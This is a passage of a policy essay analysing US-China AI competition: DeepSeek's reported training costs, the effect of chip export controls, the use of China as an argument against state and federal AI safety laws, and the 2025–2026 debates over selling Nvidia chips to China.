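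The number was real, but it covered only the chip time for the successful training run of V3, the model DeepSeek built before R1 and used as its base. According to DeepSeek's paper on V3, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. Allen points out that this left out the hundreds of experiments before the successful run and the cost of serving users. Bank of America, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, called the claim "misleading" for similar reasons. The number also left out the work that turned V3 into R1, though DeepSeek later put the cost of that at just $294,000, again counting only chip time.

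DeepSeek also did not have to rent its chips. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers and had at least the following Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Estimated number | Legal position in China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Legal until autumn 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
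| H100 | 10,000 | Never legal |
| H20 | 30,000 | Legal until April 2025 |

Saying that R1 cost $1.63 billion would be just as misleading, because the same servers could train many models and run High-Flyer's trading systems. McGuire mentions private guesses of around $500 million for the whole effort. A fairer comparison for the $5.576 million is the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, which Amodei put at a few tens of millions of dollars. On that basis, DeepSeek was perhaps five or ten times cheaper, which is impressive but far short of the hundreds of times that some headlines implied.

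DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s alone. It would have had a reason to hide any H100s, since disclosing them would have meant admitting to a breach of American law, and some Chinese media reported that it had used H100s for R1. But the analyst Ben Thompson noticed that many of DeepSeek's technical improvements compensated for slow connections between chips, which engineers with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to do. Allen considered this strong evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s and that a model like V3 could be trained on them, though it can't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company.

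### Three readings of R1

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Others concluded that the controls had failed, while McGuire and Amodei thought the controls had not yet had time to work.

It is fair to say that the first version of the controls failed. The H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them, and they were nearly as good as H100s for DeepSeek's purposes. R1 is much weaker evidence that the rules in force at its release had failed. The ban on H800s was 15 months old, but DeepSeek could still train models on the ones it already had. The memory limits were only seven weeks old, and the diffusion rule was only a week old.

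The efficiency argument is partly right too. DeepSeek developed its methods for working around slow connections between chips in response to a limit that Washington had imposed, and some of them were new even to American companies. But the company had other reasons to be good at this, since High-Flyer had traded with machine learning for years and trading firms work hard to make their computers faster. Since DeepSeek published its methods, American laboratories could also use them on far larger clusters. The controls would have helped China on balance only if the push towards efficiency was worth more to Chinese laboratories than the missing chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, didn't seem to think it was. He had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and that money had never been an obstacle.

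McGuire thinks the controls hurt Chinese laboratories more over time. To use invented numbers, a laboratory with 50,000 chips can keep up when a frontier model takes 20,000 to train, but not when it takes a million. McGuire says this was always the theory, so R1 was not a surprise. But any Chinese success could be explained away by saying that the controls have not taken full effect yet. If the theory is right, the American lead should grow as training runs get larger. McGuire does expect something like this, and suggests that China could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months by putting AI to use faster.

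### Amodei's argument for stricter controls

On January 29, nine days after R1's release, Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The essay argued that DeepSeek's success made the chip controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", and it is still the most careful case for the controls by someone who runs a frontier laboratory.

Amodei denied that DeepSeek had broken the trend of falling AI costs. Researchers constantly find ways to get the same performance from less compute (passage quoted in Willison 2025, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*), and Amodei thought costs were falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out well after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was weaker in some ways, so its much lower price was roughly in line with the trend. The surprise was that a Chinese company was the first to achieve the expected lower cost. Training models to reason, as DeepSeek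 did with R1, was so new that several companies could still do it cheaply. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" that would end once they all spent more.

Companies would use the savings from cheaper training to train better models, not to buy fewer chips. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek's tens of thousands of chips were enough for R1 but not for AI of that kind. Smugglers might bring in tens of thousands more, but millions would be much harder to hide.

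Amodei argued that the future then depended on whether China could get those millions of chips. If it could, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries having such AI. He feared that China might devote more of its AI to the military and, with its huge industrial base, take the lead. If it couldn't, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while. He suggested that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build smarter AI, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. He concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips from China.

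This argument can hold even if Beijing isn't yet racing to AGI, but only if AGI is near, needs enormous numbers of chips, and gives whoever has it first a lasting advantage. Amodei admitted that it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last. But without a lasting advantage, there is much less reason to call the controls existentially important.

A commenter on *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum post about the essay, objected that if such models appeared by 2027, China and several other countries could steal them almost immediately. As with the theft that Aschenbrenner feared, China would still need the chips to run the models at scale, so the case for the controls still holds. But the unipolar world looks less secure, since even a few copies of a very capable model might help an army or a research programme a lot.

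Controls may also fail to keep China from having millions of chips if it makes them itself. Allen considered this a greater challenge than DeepSeek. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has been producing fairly advanced 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, more than a year before the first Biden controls. Industry sources told Allen that SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, enough for millions of Huawei's AI chips a year if it made nothing else. SMIC got some of its tools from two Chinese companies that had bought them legally, supposedly to make older kinds of chip. TSMC also made many chips for Huawei, which ordered them through shell companies.

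Triolo objects that the controls might work too well. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might attack Taiwan or sabotage the data centres. The Cairo Review article also cites Amodei's own warning in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei could reply that a large lead would give the United States time to be careful. That may be true, but only if American laboratories use the time that way instead of racing one another.

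Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, as Amodei's critics have pointed out. Amodei says in his essay that the controls are not a way to duck competition. He had also argued for stricter controls a few weeks before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so the essay wasn't simply a reaction to a new rival. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that people had been "way overreacting" to the release, though he also called a new Chinese competitor at the frontier a milestone and a concern. The date by which he expected very powerful AI is still a year away.

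### Evidence since R1

Chinese developers have repeatedly said that they are short of compute, and McGuire names the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba among them. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. A month later Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% at most. He said that American laboratories could use huge amounts of compute for research, while Alibaba needed most of its own just to serve customers.

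Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages are good evidence that the controls reduced the compute available to their laboratories, though it is less clear whether they reduced it enough to matter. Executives have other reasons to complain, since a shortage excuses weak results and may bring in subsidies. But admitting that their models are behind is bad for business, and it would be odd for so many of them to do it if chips weren't a real problem.

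The size of the American lead hasn't obviously changed. Allen judged that DeepSeek's models of January 2025 were comparable to the best American ones of the previous summer, a gap of around six months. In the 2026 podcast the host, Sebastian Mallaby, put the gap at three to six months, and McGuire said it was hard to measure. If those estimates are about right, the lead had not yet grown the way McGuire's argument implies it should. But without the controls, China might have closed the gap completely. McGuire has no doubt that it would have built some of the world's largest AI data centres, since it can supply the electricity and the state would have helped to pay. We can't observe what would have happened without the controls, so a steady gap is consistent both with their being useless and with their holding China back.

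Interested parties also disagree about how far China's domestic chip industry has advanced. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Huang wants to sell chips to China, and there is little point in stopping Nvidia if Chinese chips are nearly as good as American ones. McGuire, who had helped design the controls, answered in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that China had a large shortfall in compute and that Huawei couldn't catch up.

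Weak enforcement makes the controls still harder to evaluate. By early 2024, smugglers were moving H100s into China on a large scale. Before one inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already shipped to China and attached the copies to other machines. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument against the controls was that the government couldn't enforce them, though he never heard anyone make that argument at the time. He rejects it but agrees that the bureau has been short of money for years.

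Chinese laboratories could also use remote access, renting computing power in data centres abroad without importing the chips. When McGuire spoke in 2026, DeepSeek could legally have trained its next model entirely on an American company's cloud. McGuire saw some advantage in this, because the United States could in principle switch the machines off. Mallaby wondered how anyone would know which machines to switch off if Chinese customers used front companies.

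## The China argument against AI safety laws

Export controls protect an American lead in AI by slowing China down. Another way to protect the lead is to avoid slowing American companies down, and opponents of regulation have warned since at least 2018 that American rules would help China.

That April, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), gave an early version of the warning. At a Senate hearing on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users, Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help. According to the Senate's record, Zuckerberg replied that companies should explain simply what they do with people's data and give people control over it. He also supported special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but added that American companies still had to be able to innovate, "or else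 we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

Transformer quotes the warning but omits Zuckerberg's support for special consent, which makes him sound more hostile to regulation than he was in that answer. His prepared notes were blunter, warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Neither warning relied on AGI or on evidence about what the Chinese government wanted.

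### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it covered models that took at least 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and modified versions on which someone had spent another $10 million. Developers would have had to take precautions against what the bill called critical harms, and could have been liable if they didn't. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) gives cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as examples.

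OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Legislators passed the bill anyway.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that small models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He never mentioned China. He also rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, which would be surprising if he had vetoed the bill to protect the national lead.

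There is no direct evidence that the China argument influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that a bill that also covered smaller models would have been even more likely to be vetoed. That is a good reason to doubt Newsom's objection that the bill covered only the largest models, but it doesn't show that his real reason was China. He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so he may have been worried about a local industry. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

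### The repeal of Biden's AI order

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. Among other things, the order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later Trump signed a new order meant to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House called the old requirements "onerous".

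On January 27 David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, wrote that DeepSeek's R1 showed that Trump had been right to repeal Biden's order, because it "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But DeepSeek had released R1 on the day of the repeal, and the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous summer. Competition with China may well have been one of Trump's motives, but DeepSeek's success can't have been, and Sacks was using it to defend a decision that Trump had already made.

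### What OpenAI asked the White House for

Trump's new order called for an AI Action Plan, and the White House invited suggestions. OpenAI, which had allegedly invoked a Chinese AGI project in 2017 to seek public money, submitted a 15-page response on March 13. In the covering letter, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, described an American industry approaching AGI and a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Putting both claims in one sentence suggests a race to AGI without quite asserting one, but the 2030 goal comes from Beijing's 2017 plan, which wasn't about AGI.

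OpenAI tied all five of its groups of requests to China, though some of them needed China much less than others.

| Request | Link to China | Does the request depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shield companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government from state rules on frontier models, such as SB 1047 | Chinese companies gain when American ones have to obey burdensome state laws | Partly. One set of rules is cheaper than 50 whatever China does, but that is also an argument for a binding federal law |
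| Let companies keep training AI on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the data anyway | Largely, when OpenAI presents it as a matter of national security |
| Faster permits, new power lines and public finance for data centres | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects shaped by the Chinese Communist Party | No. New transmission lines can take ten years or more, which is a problem for many industries |
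| Keep the diffusion rule's three tiers, but move more countries into the top one | China must not get advanced AI, and other countries should buy it from America | Yes |
| Quicker approval of AI tools for government use | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and army | No. Security approval takes 12 to 18 months, against one to three in the private sector |

The copyright request relied most heavily on the argument about China. American law allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission, known as fair use, and publishers and authors were arguing in court that AI training wasn't one of them. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". That would be true only if American companies had no other way to get the data. They could buy licences, which might be very expensive,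 but OpenAI didn't estimate the cost. The same reasoning would make any expense that Chinese competitors avoid a threat to national security.

Lehane complained that state legislators had proposed 781 AI bills that year, but most such bills fail. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats who oppose overriding state laws, counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. Lehane also objected that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He had a point, particularly about Chinese models that anyone can download, although SB 1047 as written would have covered any company doing business in California.

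Google also asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to deploying AI and warned that an energy shortage might drive developers abroad. The White House's Action Plan, published in July 2025, discouraged state regulation and promised faster construction and government purchasing. The plan matched much of what the industry had requested, but several of the administration's AI advisers came from technology investors and may already have held these views. When OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same office again in October, it praised the plan and asked for more help with energy.

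### The attempts to stop states from regulating AI

An executive order can't by itself override a state's law, and Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that doing so would take an act of Congress. Republicans tried to pass one in May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Later that month the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The vote was 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

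The ban covered far more than laws on frontier model safety. The Markup's *State AI Regulations Safe After Senate Strips Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) reported that the ban threatened 20 existing laws in California alone. Its supporters in the Senate shortened it to five years, but on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The Markup attributes the defeat to united Democratic opposition and a small Republican rebellion. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, one of the rebels, welcomed the result, writing that "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now".

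In November Republicans tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Trump posted that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us" (Feedbagel, *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill*). Technology companies lobbied for the measure with Sacks's support. By early December they had failed, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

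Opponents of the measure mostly raised issues other than China. The Progressive Caucus cited deepfakes, inaccurate face recognition and chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, a statement by ARI, which campaigned against the measure, says that more than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, as did unions and religious leaders. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called the measure's removal the White House's second major defeat of the year and reported that an executive order was back under discussion. Trump signed one later that month, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

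These two defeats are the clearest tests of how far the China argument moves votes, since the president, a powerful senator and much of the industry all made it and still lost. The House vote in May is weak evidence that the argument worked, because representatives were voting on a huge budget bill in which AI was a minor item. The argument may have helped to get the ban into that bill, but showing that would take testimony or documents from the people who drafted it.

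Supporters of a single national standard have since offered more in return for overriding state laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

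By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The 2025 ban, by contrast, offered no federal rules. The draft joined dozens of other AI bills in Congress, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

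### The campaign groups

Companies have also paid to make this argument to voters. Meta funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, has said that uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, Kelly said that American lawmakers who want more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Transformer, which describes these efforts, does not give the group's total spending.

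Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025, and it raised more than $100 million. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future aims to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has set up two super PACs, including one to influence AI policy in California. These sums show how much the outcome matters to the donors, but not how many voters or legislators changed their minds because of the China argument.

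### The argument in four premises

As a case against a particular safety rule, the China argument needs four premises:

1. The rule slows American companies.
2. China will not slow its own companies to match.
3. The United States therefore loses a large part of its lead.
4. Losing that much of the lead does more harm than the rule prevents.

Someone who found each premise 80% likely, given the ones above it, should find the whole argument only about 41% likely. The probabilities also depend on the type of regulation, because a requirement to publish a safety plan would slow a company much less than a ban on training large models.

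### How much safety rules slow companies down

The largest cost estimate comes from an industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which calculated that a ten-year pause on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035 (S&P Global, 2025). The estimate covers only government money, and it applies to state AI laws in general, including those on matters such as deepfakes. The China argument depends on how many months a rule like SB 1047 would delay OpenAI or Google, which this estimate doesn't measure.

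Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues the opposite, that good regulation places little burden on companies and can even speed them up, but some of the evidence is weak. A British scheme that lets financial companies test new products under supervision cut approval time by 40%, but only compared with the regulator's usual process, so it doesn't show that good regulation is faster than no regulation. Abiri also presents, as early evidence about AI regulation, a survey in which 57% of institutional investors wanted clear rules, though the investors were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

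Another of Abiri's examples almost supports the argument against AI safety laws. After Congress reformed American drug regulation, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, while the number of approvals rose. That was a great improvement for patients, but the American lead in AI was perhaps three to six months in early 2026, so a ten-month review before each release could eliminate it. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

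How long a rule holds companies back also depends on what they can do while they wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American laboratory is six months ahead and that every new model needs a month of safety testing before release. If the laboratory can train its next model during the test, its products reach customers a month late, but it keeps its six-month research lead. If it has to finish each test before starting the next model, it loses a month with each one, and after six models the lead is gone. Most of SB 1047's critics could have accepted a rule that let training continue during testing without helping China much.

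### China's binding rules

Sacks asked whether China would restrain its own companies and answered, "Obviously not". But China's binding rules on generative AI had taken effect in August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public must file details of its algorithm, pass a security assessment and keep its chatbot in line with "core socialist values". Baidu waited about six months to release Ernie, but many later models cleared the process within weeks. By March 2025, companies had registered 346 services.

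American companies face nothing quite like this. But the Chinese rules do much more to control what chatbots tell the public than to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they apply only to services offered to the public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a very powerful model and use it for its own research without going through the assessment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also reports that regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft rules, apparently to help the industry. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks that China's lenient approach gives its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

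Sacks was wrong if he meant that Chinese companies are free of regulation, but closer to the truth if he meant frontier research. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are more optimistic in their essay for The Wire China. They point out that the government has been working on a general AI law since 2023, and that Chinese experts launched a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes in February 2025. The law doesn't slow anyone down while officials are still drafting it, but their work on it makes it harder to claim that Beijing will never accept limits.

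The delays caused by American and Chinese rules partly cancel out. If American rules delay American developers by *a* months and Chinese rules delay Chinese developers by *c* months, the American lead shrinks by *a* − *c* months. Censorship counts towards *c* just as safety testing does, because only the length of the delay affects the lead.

### What a few months are worth

Abiri argues that a lead in AI doesn't last long enough to be worth sacrificing safety for. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These figures probably exaggerate how far China caught up, since the gap on any test must shrink as both models approach full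 marks.

The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and its private investors put $109 billion into AI in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. If that advantage produced a lead of only a few months, the cost of some extra safety tests is unlikely to change the lead much. Delays could matter more, because a company can't easily use money to make up lost time, and a short lead leaves less time to spare.

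Defenders of the China argument can reply that a few months might be decisive if recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into a large one. On this view, the United States could regulate once it was safely ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they describe another argument for speed. Safety researchers may need the most capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so slowing AI development might also slow safety research.

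Defenders of the China argument also have a good point about Chinese open-weight models. If anyone can download a Chinese model that is six months behind the best American ones, an American safety rule keeps a dangerous ability from criminals for only about six months. That delay still gives software companies time to fix vulnerabilities and governments time to prepare. And if the danger is losing control of the most advanced AI, the leading laboratories will encounter it first, so the availability of less advanced models matters little.

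Abiri accepts the goal of national security and argues that deregulation fails to achieve it. If the United States drops a rule to gain a month on China, and China drops one in response, neither country gets ahead and both have more dangerous AI. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation". By itself, this argument supports an agreement with China, but it doesn't show that the United States should regulate alone, because a country that expects no agreement may still prefer to keep the month it gained.

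The case for regulating AI even if China doesn't is that careless development also endangers the country that does it. A stolen or badly guarded American model could help a foreign intelligence agency or a terrorist group, and American safety rules might prevent that. Amodei warned senators in 2023 that AI would pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to American security within two or three years. In the same testimony he opposed pausing AI development, because that would hand power to America's adversaries. The two positions are consistent, since a country can require safety tests without pausing development. A pause would shrink the American lead far more than anything in SB 1047, so the China argument is stronger against the proposals to slow frontier AI that became prominent in September 2026.

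## Selling chips to keep China dependent, 2025 and 2026

Trump's officials cited Chinese competition as a reason to drop AI rules, yet several of them also wanted to sell China more chips. They saw the competition as a contest for market share, which the country whose chips and software the world uses would win. On this view, selling Nvidia chips to Chinese laboratories takes customers away from Huawei.

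### The market-share model

According to Transformer, David Sacks argued that having Chinese AI systems run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

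The argument relies on the difficulty of switching away from Nvidia's chips. A laboratory that uses them usually writes its software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rewrite and retest much of it to move to Huawei's chips. So each sale makes the next one more likely. Each sale also leaves Huawei with less money for research and fewer customers to find faults in its products. After some years of such sales, Washington could threaten to cut off a supply that China couldn't easily replace.

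Selling chips to keep China dependent makes most sense if AGI is a long way off, as Sriram Krishnan and some of Trump's other advisers believed. A lasting hold on the Chinese market might then be worth more than a temporary lead in compute. If AGI is only a few years away, Chinese laboratories could use the chips to build it before their dependence gave Washington any leverage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis from December 2026, describes a similar disagreement over recursive self-improvement. Nvidia's Jensen Huang plays it down as another step in the normal development of AI, while Anthropic thinks the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute.

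People who favour sales can accept that Beijing wants AGI, but they have to be right about how Beijing will respond, because the plan fails if it won't let its companies become dependent on the chips.

Nvidia would profit from the policy whether or not it made China dependent. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among others, also lobbied against stronger controls. Sacks and Krishnan had been technology investors.

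### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to comply with the Biden-era controls. IFP, a Washington think tank that had called for such a step, reported in *The H20 Problem* that more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, were pending export to companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

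In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. The policy depended on Chinese buyers relying on American chips, but the ban, though it lasted only about three months, had shown them that Washington could stop their supply at any time.

### Licences for the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the U.S. government taking 25%. This was a much bigger concession because the H200 scores nearly 16,000 on the Bureau of Industry and Security's measure of processing performance, more than six times the H20's score and more than three times the limit of 4,800 set in 2023.

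The change took effect on January 15, 2026, through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips scoring below 21,000, with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that they would refuse it. The bureau attached several conditions:

- Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States.
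- Sales to China could not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, and the application had to list any remote users from China and certain other countries.

The bureau justified the rule by citing the benefits of American leadership in AI and did not mention making China dependent. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a policy memo, described the decision as a move from strict exclusion towards managed access. The conditions fit that description better than Lutnick's, because a seller trying to make customers dependent wouldn't normally cap their purchases and ask for a list of their users.

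Although the H200 came out in March 2024, IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 still mainly used chips of its generation. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that sales at the maximum allowed would add more than 250% to the processing power China was otherwise expected to have in 2026. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would match Colossus 2, the giant data centre of Elon Musk's xAI, as it stood in March 2026.

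These estimates point to a problem with selling older chips. A chip has to be good enough for Chinese laboratories to prefer it to Huawei's, but not good enough to help them catch up. The H200 was good enough for them to prefer it, but probably also good enough to help them catch up.

### What Beijing told its companies

Beijing started discouraging purchases within weeks of the H20's return. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then pressed companies to avoid it. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. A month later, the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips.

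Nvidia told investors that it sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, less than 1% of the orders pending before the April ban.

The H200 met similar resistance. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told their agents not to let the chip in. Beijing then required buyers to get its approval, and at first Nvidia apparently sold none, as Graylin noted. Rhodium treats cancelling the H200 licences as a meaningful way to tighten controls, which suggests that some sales may have followed.

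Sacks and Lutnick seem to have been right that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips, but they seem to have misjudged how the Chinese government would respond. It was prepared to stop the companies from buying them. Beijing's plans had called for self-reliance in technology for years, so this shouldn't have been a great surprise.

Supporters of sales can fairly reply that their policy came too late. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the 2022 controls had already pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips and methods. If Washington had never restricted chips, Beijing might have trusted American suppliers more than it did after three years of bans. Lutnick's remark about addiction, which Chinese officials could also hear, can't have increased that trust. But the Chinese state had been investing heavily in chips since 2014, so the controls can at most have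 sped up an existing policy.

Beijing's refusals are also evidence against the belief that China is racing to AGI. A government that thought AGI was near and decisive would probably have taken every H200 it could get and worried about self-reliance later. Beijing instead gave up compute in the short term to protect a domestic industry, as one would expect of a government with a longer horizon. This choice is better evidence than the wording of a plan, because Beijing had to give something up to make it. It gave up less than it appeared to, though, if Chinese laboratories could get American chips in other ways.

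### How far Huawei can replace Nvidia

DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. DeepSeek also published its code for running models on Huawei's chips, which should make it easier for other companies to switch. The market-share model predicts the opposite, that DeepSeek would find it too expensive to leave Nvidia because it had built its earlier models on Nvidia's chips.

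However, the statement covers only running a finished model for users, and training a model is harder to move to new chips. DeepSeek also has reason to please a government that wants companies to buy from Huawei.

Huawei's main problem is quantity. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even at that rate, the total computing power of its chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia's chips were improving so quickly. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, compared an estimated 6.89 million chips in 2026, measured in Nvidia B300 equivalents, with between 62,000 and 160,000 from Huawei.

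Epoch AI is even less optimistic about Huawei because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which Washington restricted in December 2024. If Huawei uses only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplied in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

By these estimates, Chinese companies can't do without American chips any time soon, whatever Beijing tells them. The estimates also weaken the case for selling Nvidia chips to hold Huawei back. Huawei can already sell nearly everything it makes, so Nvidia would take little business from it until Huawei has chips to spare.

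### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips continued after Beijing discouraged official purchases. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, that is about 750,000 to a million chips. In early 2025, Amodei thought smugglers might bring in tens of thousands.

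Some of the evidence comes from public trade data. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note that the servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times those Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, whereas China records where the goods were made, so only China's figures count a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia as trade between the two. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but the average price of those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia was between $350,000 and $450,000, which is what a server full of AI chips costs.

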